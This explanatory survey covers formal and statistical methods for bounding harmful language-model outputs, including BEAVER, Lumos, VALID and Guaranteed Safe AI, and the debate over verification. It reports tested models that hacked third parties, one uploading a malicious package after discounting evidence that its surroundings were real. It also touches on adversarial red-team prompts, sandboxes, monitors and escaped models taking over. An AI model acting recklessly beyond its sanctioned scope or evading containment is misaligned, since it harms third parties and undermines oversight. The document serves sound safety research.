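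BEAVER is a branch-and-bound method, like the leading image verifiers, but it branches on the model's outputs and does not bound the values inside the network. The amount of computation it needs depends on how many likely continuations there are, so it works on models with 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition.

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They used three requirements:

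- Privacy: the response contains none of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Responses could have up to 16 tokens.
- Secure code: the completed code matches none of 64 patterns that indicate a security flaw, within 32 tokens.
- Toxicity: a small classifier never gives the response a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, within 32 tokens.

Each requirement came with 300 prompts that combined a benchmark request with adversarial instructions. The researchers called a prompt risky if the model's probability of breaking the requirement was provably above 10%, safe if it was provably at most 10%, and open if the bounds on P were too loose to decide. The table gives the number of prompts in each category and the average bounds on P where available.

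| Model | Privacy: limits on P | Privacy: risky, safe, open | Secure code: risky, safe, open | Toxicity: limits on P | Toxicity: risky, safe, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.3–51.7% | 153, 147, 0 | 103, 54, 143 | 68.4–90.8% | 54, 142, 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.7–53.6% | 145, 151, 4 | 117, 59, 124 | 3.1–31.7% | 281, 1, 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.0–51.3% | 162, 86, 52 | 120, 19, 161 | 0.4–39.4% | 262, 0, 38 |
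| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.6–48.6% | 157, 124, 19 | 97, 57, 146 | 56.6–78.6% | 93, 74, 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.0–52.3% | 151, 133, 16 | 155, 25, 120 | 2.2–23.7% | 279, 1, 20 |

The limits are tight for email addresses, where the response is short and a few candidates take up most of the probability. They are much looser for toxicity, with an average gap of 21 to 39 percentage points, and between 40% and 54% of the secure-code prompts stayed open. Lowering the tolerance helps, but at a steep price, as these results for Qwen3-4B on secure code show:

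| Tolerance | Model runs per prompt | Average gap | Prompts settled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 219 | 39.3 points | 124 |
| 0.1% | 1,161 | 24.7 points | 157 |
| 0.01% | 6,126 | 15.3 points | 201 |

Longer responses make this worse. If the most likely token always had a probability of 90%, even the most likely response would fall below a tolerance of 0.1% after 66 tokens. BEAVER could still find early violations but could rarely prove a prompt safe. To save memory, it also discards very unlikely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved. On code and toxicity, this left about 2% of the probability unresolved on average, so these runs could not have shown that violations are as rare as one in a thousand.

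Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky toxicity prompts as a sampling method. That method was unusually strict because it counted only the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it had drawn. It could draw at least 78 responses per prompt. For Gemma-3-12B, where on average more than two thirds of responses were toxic, an ordinary statistical estimate from 78 responses would have identified most of the risky prompts with high confidence. BEAVER's advantage in such cases is certainty, which takes about two minutes per prompt.

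The guarantee holds for one set of weights, one exact prompt, one oracle and one maximum length. It also requires the program to draw tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities, while many deployed systems adjust these to favour more likely tokens. Small numerical differences can also affect results, and Wadhwa and colleagues attribute minor discrepancies between their runs partly to variation in the probabilities that the serving software returned.

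Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and BEAVER can't enumerate all the possible chains. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and computed bounds only for the answer that followed. On secure code, among chains whose draft code passed the check, 22% led to a provably risky answer for one model and 49% for another, so checking the draft isn't enough. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, so these figures don't show that the models abandoned a secure solution.

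### Proving that harm is possible but rare

For well-trained models, harmful responses may be so unlikely that neither sampling nor a search by probability would find one. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also use the model's internal activations to guide the search. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses to a prompt and compute the average difference between the activations on the two groups. They then prioritize unfinished texts that are likely and whose activations point in the harmful direction. Whenever the oracle flags a text, they add its probability to a running total.

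This total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm even if the direction guides the search poorly, though the search then finds less and the bound is looser. The method needs an oracle that labels every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful, and the bound applies only to one prompt at one sampling setting.

With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the method found a lower bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 gives a harmful response to one prompt. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful response, so its confidence interval ran from zero to 28%. Together, the results place the true probability between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 28%, so a developer learns that the risk isn't zero but not whether it is large enough to matter. The flagged responses may be more useful than the bound, since the developer can train the model against them.

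A lower bound on harm can prove that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented Nazeri and colleagues' search and ran it with BEAVER's budget on 50 prompts per task. It certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did in every setting, for example 20 against 47 for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity. However, this comparison used a threshold of 10%, so it didn't test the very rare events that the search is designed to find.

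### Bounds over a distribution of prompts

A developer usually cares about more than one prompt. Lumos, by Chaudhary and colleagues, is a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts and the requirement that responses should meet. Its programs generate prompts from a graph. With a medical graph, for instance, a program can pick a random drug, follow one link to a disease the drug treats and another to a disease for which it is dangerous, and fill in the template "Which drug treats … and is contraindicated for …?" A program can also generate a whole conversation by following a random path through a graph of linked questions.

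The program draws n prompts independently, runs the model on each, and has a judge decide whether the response is acceptable. The judge can be a fixed rule, a classifier or another language model. Lumos then computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the number of successes, which generalises the zero-failure bound to any number of failures. The lower end of the interval is the success rate at which the probability of at least this many successes would be 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the probability of at most this many would be 2.5%.

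To study privacy, Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER, sampling prompts and using BEAVER to bound the responses to each one. They found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompt distributions. In another test, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe responses at least 90% of the time in driving scenarios with right turns in the rain.

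Wadhwa and colleagues later applied the same combination to their own 300 prompts per task. BEAVER classed 153 of the privacy prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B, so between 45.2% and 56.8% of all prompts in that distribution would get this label, again with 95% confidence. This range is the share of prompts with more than a 10% chance of a leak, whereas the 24% from Lumos is the chance of a leak itself. A closer comparison uses the table of limits, where the average chance of a leak on the 300 prompts was at least 48.3%. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is at least 41% over the whole distribution. This doesn't conflict with the 24% from Lumos, because both are lower bounds.

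Only the lower end of the interval is a valid bound on the true share of risky prompts, because open prompts count as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, the interval is 29.0% to 40.0%. But 143 of the 300 prompts stayed open, and if all of them were risky, the share in the sample would be 82%.

These guarantees require the model, the judge and the prompt distribution to stay the same. A provider that updated the judge halfway through the test would violate this requirement. Chaudhary and colleagues also require that tools carry no information from one sample to the next and keep behaving the same way. The prompt distribution can also be narrow. Wadhwa and colleagues' privacy distribution has 10,000 prompts, all derived from 50 underlying requests. An attacker isn't limited to those prompts, so a low failure rate on them would be weak evidence of safety. A high failure rate is more informative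 because it shows that the model often fails on prompts that already exist.

The oracle also limits what the results mean. The privacy check counts any listed address, even one the model guessed from a company's naming pattern rather than memorised.

### Certifying the judge

When the judge is a language model, its mistakes carry over into every bound that relies on it. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds how often a safety judge is wrong. The method adapts an existing judge to labelled pairs of prompts and responses, then certifies the result on the same examples. An error rate measured on training data is normally too low, because training may have fitted the quirks of those examples. A PAC-Bayes bound corrects for this by adding a penalty for the complexity of what the judge learned.

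A simpler bound of the same type shows how the penalty works. Suppose a file of b bits describes all the changes that training made to the judge. With n independent examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − β for every possible file at once:

true error ≤ error on the examples + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/β))/(2n))

The proof divides the permitted failure probability β among all possible files, giving a file of b bits a share of β/2ᵇ. No file may be the beginning of another, which ensures that the shares add up to at most β. For each file, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between measured and true error, with a failure probability of at most that file's share. All the bounds therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − β, so the guarantee applies to whichever file training produces.

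The description must therefore be short. Lamb and colleagues reduce the adaptation of an 8-billion-parameter judge to one number per layer, round each number to two bits, and use a single scale for all the layers, so the whole adaptation takes 80 bits. In the formula above, with β = 0.05, this adds a penalty of about one percentage point to the error on a dataset of 300,567 examples, and about 19 points on one of 792. Standard fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, needs at least 800,000 bits on the larger dataset. The penalty is then about 96 points, which makes the bound useless.

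Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, and they tested five judges with up to 8 billion parameters on four datasets. On the largest dataset, BeaverTails, the certified error of their most compact judges was between 16.9% and 22.6%. Compression raised these judges' error rate on test data by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points compared with standard fine-tuning.

Such an error rate limits what the judge can support. A harmful response either gets flagged or is a mistake by the judge, so

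share of harmful responses ≤ share flagged + judge's error rate

If a judge with a certified error rate of 16.9% flags 2% of a model's responses, the true share of harmful responses could be as high as 18.9%. The error rate also counts missed harm and false alarms together. If 10% of responses were harmful, a judge that flagged nothing would have an error rate of only 10%.

The bound applies as long as the monitored model, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the distribution of user prompts stay fixed. Lamb and colleagues leave shifts in these to future work. The starting judge must also be independent of the examples. A judge already trained on the same public dataset wouldn't meet this condition.

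### Bounds for every prompt

Emde and colleagues drop the distribution and consider any prompt that an attacker could write. They aim to keep a specialised chatbot, such as one for health questions, from answering on other topics. Their certificate for a given output string y is a cap ε_y such that

∀x: probability of output y given prompt x ≤ ε_y

This is a global guarantee in the strictest sense, since x ranges over all prompts. Their method, VALID, achieves it by adding a second model. The main model L is a capable language model, while the guide G is a much smaller one that has seen only text from the intended domain. Given a prompt x, the system works as follows:

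1. Draw a response y from L, and let N be its length in tokens.
2. Compute the probability L(y | x) that L gives to y after this prompt, and the probability G(y) that the guide gives to y without seeing the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) is at most kN, return y.
4. Otherwise try again, up to T times in all, and then refuse to answer.

The combined system satisfies

probability of output y given prompt x ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

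The proof has two cases. If y fails the test for prompt x, the system never returns it. If y passes, then L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). Each attempt returns y with probability at most L(y | x), and there are at most T attempts, so the probability of returning y is at most T·2^(kN)·G(y). The prompt doesn't appear in this bound because the guide doesn't take it as input.

For a response of 20 tokens with k = 5 and T = 1, 2^(kN) is about 10³⁰. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.001, then G(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰ and the cap is about 10⁻³⁰. If the guide instead gives each token a probability of 0.05, as it might for a response about health, the cap is far above 1 and doesn't restrict the response.

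The main model L doesn't appear in the bound either, so a developer can retrain or replace it without losing the guarantee. The guide, k, T and the test must stay fixed, and the system must compute L(y | x) with the same settings it uses to draw responses. The guarantee doesn't help a developer who publishes the weights of L, since users can then run L without the guide. Wadhwa and colleagues give this as a reason to certify the model itself.

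Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide of 184 million parameters. General-knowledge questions and answers served as the forbidden outputs. A cap of 10⁻⁵ on every forbidden string in the test set caused the system to reject 15% of good medical answers. They also ran a medical benchmark in which a question counted only if the main model answered it correctly and the system accepted the reference answer:

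| Cap on each forbidden test string | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Most forbidden strings have a cap far below the highest one. At a setting that rejected 10% of good answers, 95% of the forbidden strings had caps below 10⁻¹⁰ in each of three test domains. Using the guide alone would avoid the need for a cap, but it answers questions much worse than the main model does.

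However, each cap applies to only one exact string. A 20-token message with four interchangeable wordings for each token has 4²⁰ versions, or about 10¹². If each version has a cap of 10⁻¹⁰, the caps add up to about 100. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the caps don't rule out the system producing some version of the message every time.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute this total, and certify the worst string in a finite test set instead. But they also suggest that, with a cap of 10⁻⁹, a service handling 10 requests per second could limit out-of-domain responses from such a set to about one a year. That rate is about 315 million requests a year, so the estimate is right for a single string. For a set of 1,000 strings, the same cap allows up to about 315 such responses a year.

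In principle, the guide could bound the total. For forbidden strings of length N, the caps add up to T · 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide produces any of them. In the 20-token example, that probability would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰ for the bound to be informative, and no amount of sampling could confirm this.

The guide is also a crude check on content. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so it may accept "once a year" as an answer to how often someone should shower if that phrase appeared in its training text about tax returns. Emde and colleagues expect it to miss the difference between similar sentences with opposite meanings. They describe VALID as suited to "shushing" a model, not to aligning it.

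The table compares the guarantees for one prompt, a distribution of prompts and every prompt.

| | BEAVER | Lumos | VALID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts covered | One exact prompt | Most prompts drawn from a stated distribution, or the average over them | Every possible prompt |
| Outputs covered | All responses up to a maximum length | Whatever the judge examines, or all short responses when combined with BEAVER | One exact string at a time |
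| What must hold | Fixed weights and sampling settings | Independent prompts, and a fixed model, judge and distribution | A fixed guide and test that users can't bypass |
| Type of guarantee | Certain, apart from rounding | Holds with a stated confidence, such as 95% | Certain for each string, with no useful total |
| Who defines harm | Whoever writes the oracle | Whoever chooses the judge and designs the prompts | Whoever selects the guide's training text and the forbidden test strings |

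### Proofs about the steps around the model

Many systems pass a language model's output through ordinary software, which searches documents, adds up scores or carries out commands. Koomullil uses the proof assistant Lean to prove statements about this software, but leaves the model itself unverified. The proofs depend on a stated list of assumptions about language, such as that a component correctly recognises when a document contradicts a claim.

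Koomullil describes a medical assistant that breaks a recommendation into separate claims and reports that its documents support 95% of them. A score based only on support would not show whether one of the claims contradicts the drug's label. The certificate tracks support and contradiction separately and proves that the software blocks an answer whenever the weight of contradicted claims exceeds a threshold. In a test with contradictions inserted into a public dataset, the check caught every contradiction and blocked 6.4% of good answers. A simpler method based on embedding similarity had to block at least 26.6% of good answers to catch them all. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over earlier versions of this test, so the result needs confirmation on other data.

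The same approach can block a model's proposed action until there is a proof that certain conditions hold. On a small simulated file system, it blocked 67% of deliberately unsafe actions, which was more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns but short of Koomullil's target of 95%. The proofs were valid, but the required conditions didn't cover the remaining third of the unsafe actions.

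## Arguments about guarantees for open-ended behaviour

Better conditions might have caught the unsafe actions that Koomullil's method missed. A more basic objection is that no program could check a property as general as "never helps with an attack", however carefully someone defined it. Those who object often cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. But the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and a language model with fixed weights and a limited prompt length is much simpler.

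### Undecidable or only intractable

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem states that every question about what programs do is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

If a checker could determine whether any given program ever prints the word "attack", it could also determine whether any given program stops. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden, then prints "attack" if P stops. The new program prints the word exactly when P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops, so no such checker exists.

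This argument needs programs that might run forever. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token and accepts prompts only up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

A question about the model's next token is decidable, because a checker could in principle run the model on every possible prompt, but this method is intractable. A machine that had tested 10³⁰ prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10⁴⁸.

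However, a short proof can cover a large number of inputs. The small example network has infinitely many inputs, and two formulas determine its maximum. A few lines of algebra prove that VALID's cap on the probability of one output string holds for every prompt. The NP-completeness of network verification doesn't rule out a short proof either, because it is a worst-case result and a developer needs a proof about only one network.

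A requirement on the model's output can reintroduce undecidability. Suppose the model writes code, and every program it writes must eventually stop. One short program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Showing that this program never stops amounts to proving Goldbach's conjecture. There are only finitely many programs of a given length, but no single method can sort them into those that stop and those that don't for every length. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a requirement that is easy to check, such as a time limit on each program.

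### Agents with memory and tools

An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, with access to tools such as a web browser and to files it can read later. Dale Schuurmans showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that a fixed language model with an external memory can carry out any computation that a computer program can. The model only has to read a stored symbol, then choose what to write and where to look next. If the agent's memory and running time are unlimited, no algorithm can determine, for every initial content of the memory, whether the agent will ever take a given action.

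Real agents have limits, which make questions about their behaviour decidable again. Exhaustive search is even less feasible, though, because an agent that must stop after 100 steps and reads a 1,000-token tool result at each step has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible histories.

More importantly, the agent's inputs now depend on the world. A web page may contain anything, and its content may depend on what the agent did earlier. A proof must either cover every possible input or assume that some cannot occur, just as the water tank proof assumed a limit on the inflow.

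In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026). Impossibility theorems in the tradition of Gödel and Turing rule out any method that settles every case, but they still allow proofs about particular systems, especially those designed to be easy to verify.

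### Harm that depends on the world

Some safety properties depend on the state of the world as well as the model's input and output. Suppose a model receives text x and takes action f(x), and whether harm results depends on both f(x) and the state of the world, w. If w can differ while x stays the same, no condition on x and f(x) alone can separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones.

Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September, and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.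 The same text and actions would have harmed nobody if the models had really been in a simulation.

A specification could forbid such uploads everywhere, but that would over-approximate harm and stop the model from doing the security test its operators wanted.

Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This failure does concern the relation between input and output, so someone could try to specify that a model must stop when the evidence suggests a real target. They would have to define "evidence" precisely enough for a verifier to check. Even a model that always met this requirement could still do harm if the text contained no clue that the target was real.

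### Putting the world into the proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include the world in the proof. Among their co-authors are Christian Szegedy, who helped to discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
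- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

In the water tank example, the equation for the tank's level was the world model, "the level never exceeds 1" was the specification, and the calculation of possible levels served as the verifier. For more complex systems, the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm never happens.

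Supporters want proofs because testing only covers failures that somebody thought to test for. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that a proof can exclude whole classes of misbehaviour without anyone anticipating the method, which matters most for a superintelligent system whose plans people couldn't foresee. It adds that someone must specify the right property.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in a published catalogue of catastrophic AI risks. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Tegmark and Omohundro would build proofs into the infrastructure that such a plot depends on, including the machines that synthesise DNA.

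### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

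Many of the most serious threats also involve living things, which are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect model would need data about its starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

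For misinformation, it isn't even clear what to model. A chatbot's developer can't know whether a user will post a response online or put it in a speech, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

Dickson's last objection applies even if the proof is correct. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser would have to know that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. The user of a chatbot on a remote server can't inspect anything. Dickson therefore expects any guarantee about a physical system to need intensive and continuous inspection.

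### Replies and what remains in dispute

Several replies accuse Dickson of attacking a stronger proposal than the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. Dickson had anticipated part of this answer. He accepts that models can give useful estimates of failure rates, but says engineers never treat such estimates as guarantees.

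A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most p whenever the world model is right, and let q be the probability that it is wrong in some way that matters. Then

true probability of harm ≤ p + q

If p is one in a billion and q is one in a thousand, nearly all of the bound comes from q, which the proof does not constrain. Better verifiers don't help with this because they lower only p, and lowering q requires evidence about the world.

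Another reply is that the proposals need much less biology than Dickson supposes. A proof that a synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens is about the machine and the list, so it doesn't require simulating a patient. This is a fair correction, but such a proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences that nobody has listed, and an AI might invent one.

Defenders also point to the world's five million bridges, which people cross every day. Engineers assume heavier loads and weaker materials than they expect, a form of over-approximation, rather than modelling each bridge atom by atom. This works because physics limits how much weight fits on a bridge, but nobody knows a comparable limit on what a text could persuade a reader to do.

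*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's co-authors, proposes the approach for systems that might be unsafe to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. In the main dispute over the reply, a critic asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The critic also asked what share of valuable work would remain if such systems were used only for tasks with formally checkable results. This is the approach's main limitation, since many of the things people want from an assistant have no checkable definition of success.

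Omohundro argued in a reply to Dickson that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. This is true but unhelpful for a bounded model and a checkable requirement, because a list of all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ cases would count as a proof. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the proof is short or that the world model is accurate.

Omohundro's argument was stronger on AI's ability to find proofs. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and AI has since met that forecast. However, Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would soon help as much with models, specifications and data, and those are still the weaker part of the argument.

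### What supporters have built since 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas, since 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand of its Safeguarded AI programme and moved the strand's £18 million to tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann (2026) attributes the change to frontier AI advancing faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely.

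The tools should be able to express specifications such as a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and later ones may include energy grids, medical devices and scientific models. Ammann's list of targets does not include a general-purpose assistant.

The plan includes monitors that check whether new observations still fit the world model. A proof relative to a world model assumes that the model is right but can't show it, so the monitors check that assumption. One critic called such monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The objection is mistaken because the guarantee depends on the assumption being checked.

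The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann's main evidence that verified systems can withstand attack comes from an earlier US programme, HACMS. Its verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The proofs were about software and did not model how people behave.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

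Understanding how a network reaches its answers might also make proofs shorter. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers with one attention layer, trained to pick the largest number in a list. If the list has four numbers, each from a set of 64, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but this becomes impractical as the lists get longer.

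The networks had learned to pay most attention to the largest number and then copy it to the output. An idealised version shows how this knowledge shortens the proof. Suppose the number t gets an attention score of 4t. A transformer exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so the largest number gets e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of a number one smaller. In the worst case, the other three numbers are all just one smaller, and the largest still gets

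1/(1 + 3e⁻⁴) ≈ 95%

of the attention. If each number votes for itself in proportion to its share, the largest always wins. The proof needs only the 64 attention scores and a 64 by 64 table of votes, about 4,000 values in place of nearly 17 million lists.

Real weights don't fit the explanation exactly. Suppose each score can be off by up to 1.5 for no reason that anyone can identify. The proof must then allow for the largest number's score being 1.5 too low and its rival's 1.5 too high, which cuts the gap from 4 to 1. The guaranteed share of attention falls to

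1/(1 + 3e⁻¹) ≈ 48%

Three copies of the rival could then outvote the largest number, so the proof fails, although the network may get every list right.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy. They identified unexplained errors, which they call structureless, as the main obstacle to proving such bounds for larger networks. Each layer passes its errors to the next, and a worst-case bound must cover the case where they all reinforce one another. If the bound on the error tripled at each layer, it would grow by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁴ over 30 layers.

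A later paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) by Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, studies a ReLU layer in another small network, which does clock arithmetic. It interprets the layer as approximating an integral by adding up rectangles, and uses this interpretation to bound the layer's behaviour without trying every input.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. The proof was about three times as fast as testing every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for fewer than half of the networks. That speedup is modest for a task whose full mathematical structure was known in advance.

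Nobody has a comparable explanation of a large language model. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that this has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. There has been more progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools now support some of Anthropic's monitors, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They can provide evidence about what a model is doing, but a compact proof needs an explanation with bounded errors.

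### Proving the software around the model

Ordinary software is much easier to verify, because programmers wrote it in pieces with intended purposes. Gross and Agrawal also co-wrote Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length as 180 million lines, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) gives it as a billion.

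No person could read either amount, but a proof checker can check it mechanically. The proofs cover the compiled programs that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. People still have to check what the proofs assume. According to Keles, users must trust the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux, the definition of the property, and the proof checker. He describes the property as freedom from crashes, and argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" without naming the property.

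*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports the results of testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the proof was written. The proof didn't cover the runtime. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes the problem more generally, as gaps between the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality.

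Other projects focus on the systems that AI runs on. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a data-centre design that uses one-way data links and formally verified protocols to protect model weights from hostile states. In *High Voltage*, a Galois project funded by RAND, two companies are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux code that sets up WireGuard connections, a common kind of encrypted link.

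Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods experts in June 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), they asked whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. This is a separate question from whether the AI behaves well.

A proof about a sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs, makes the difference clear. It might establish that

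∀ outputs y of the model: the sandbox sends nothing to an outside address

The statement covers every output the model could produce, so it holds for a malicious model as well as a harmless one. It requires neither a world model of human beings nor an explanation of the weights, and it still holds when a new model replaces the old one. Because it holds whatever the model does, it provides no evidence about how the model behaves. Similarly, a proof that the software running a network calculates its outputs correctly would guarantee only that the outputs follow from the weights, even when those outputs are bad answers.

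Effective isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents regardless of what the models believed about their surroundings. But the fault was in the configuration, so a proof about the sandbox's code would have helped only if it also covered the settings in use. Verified infrastructure could also limit the damage after a failure. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* suggests that taking over might be harder for a model that had escaped its developer's control if the power grid were much better protected.

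A useful system can't be completely isolated. An assistant has to send its answers to someone, and a coding agent has to deliver code. A verified filter can block a listed address or an unauthorised command, but bad advice reaches the user through the channel that the sandbox is supposed to leave open.
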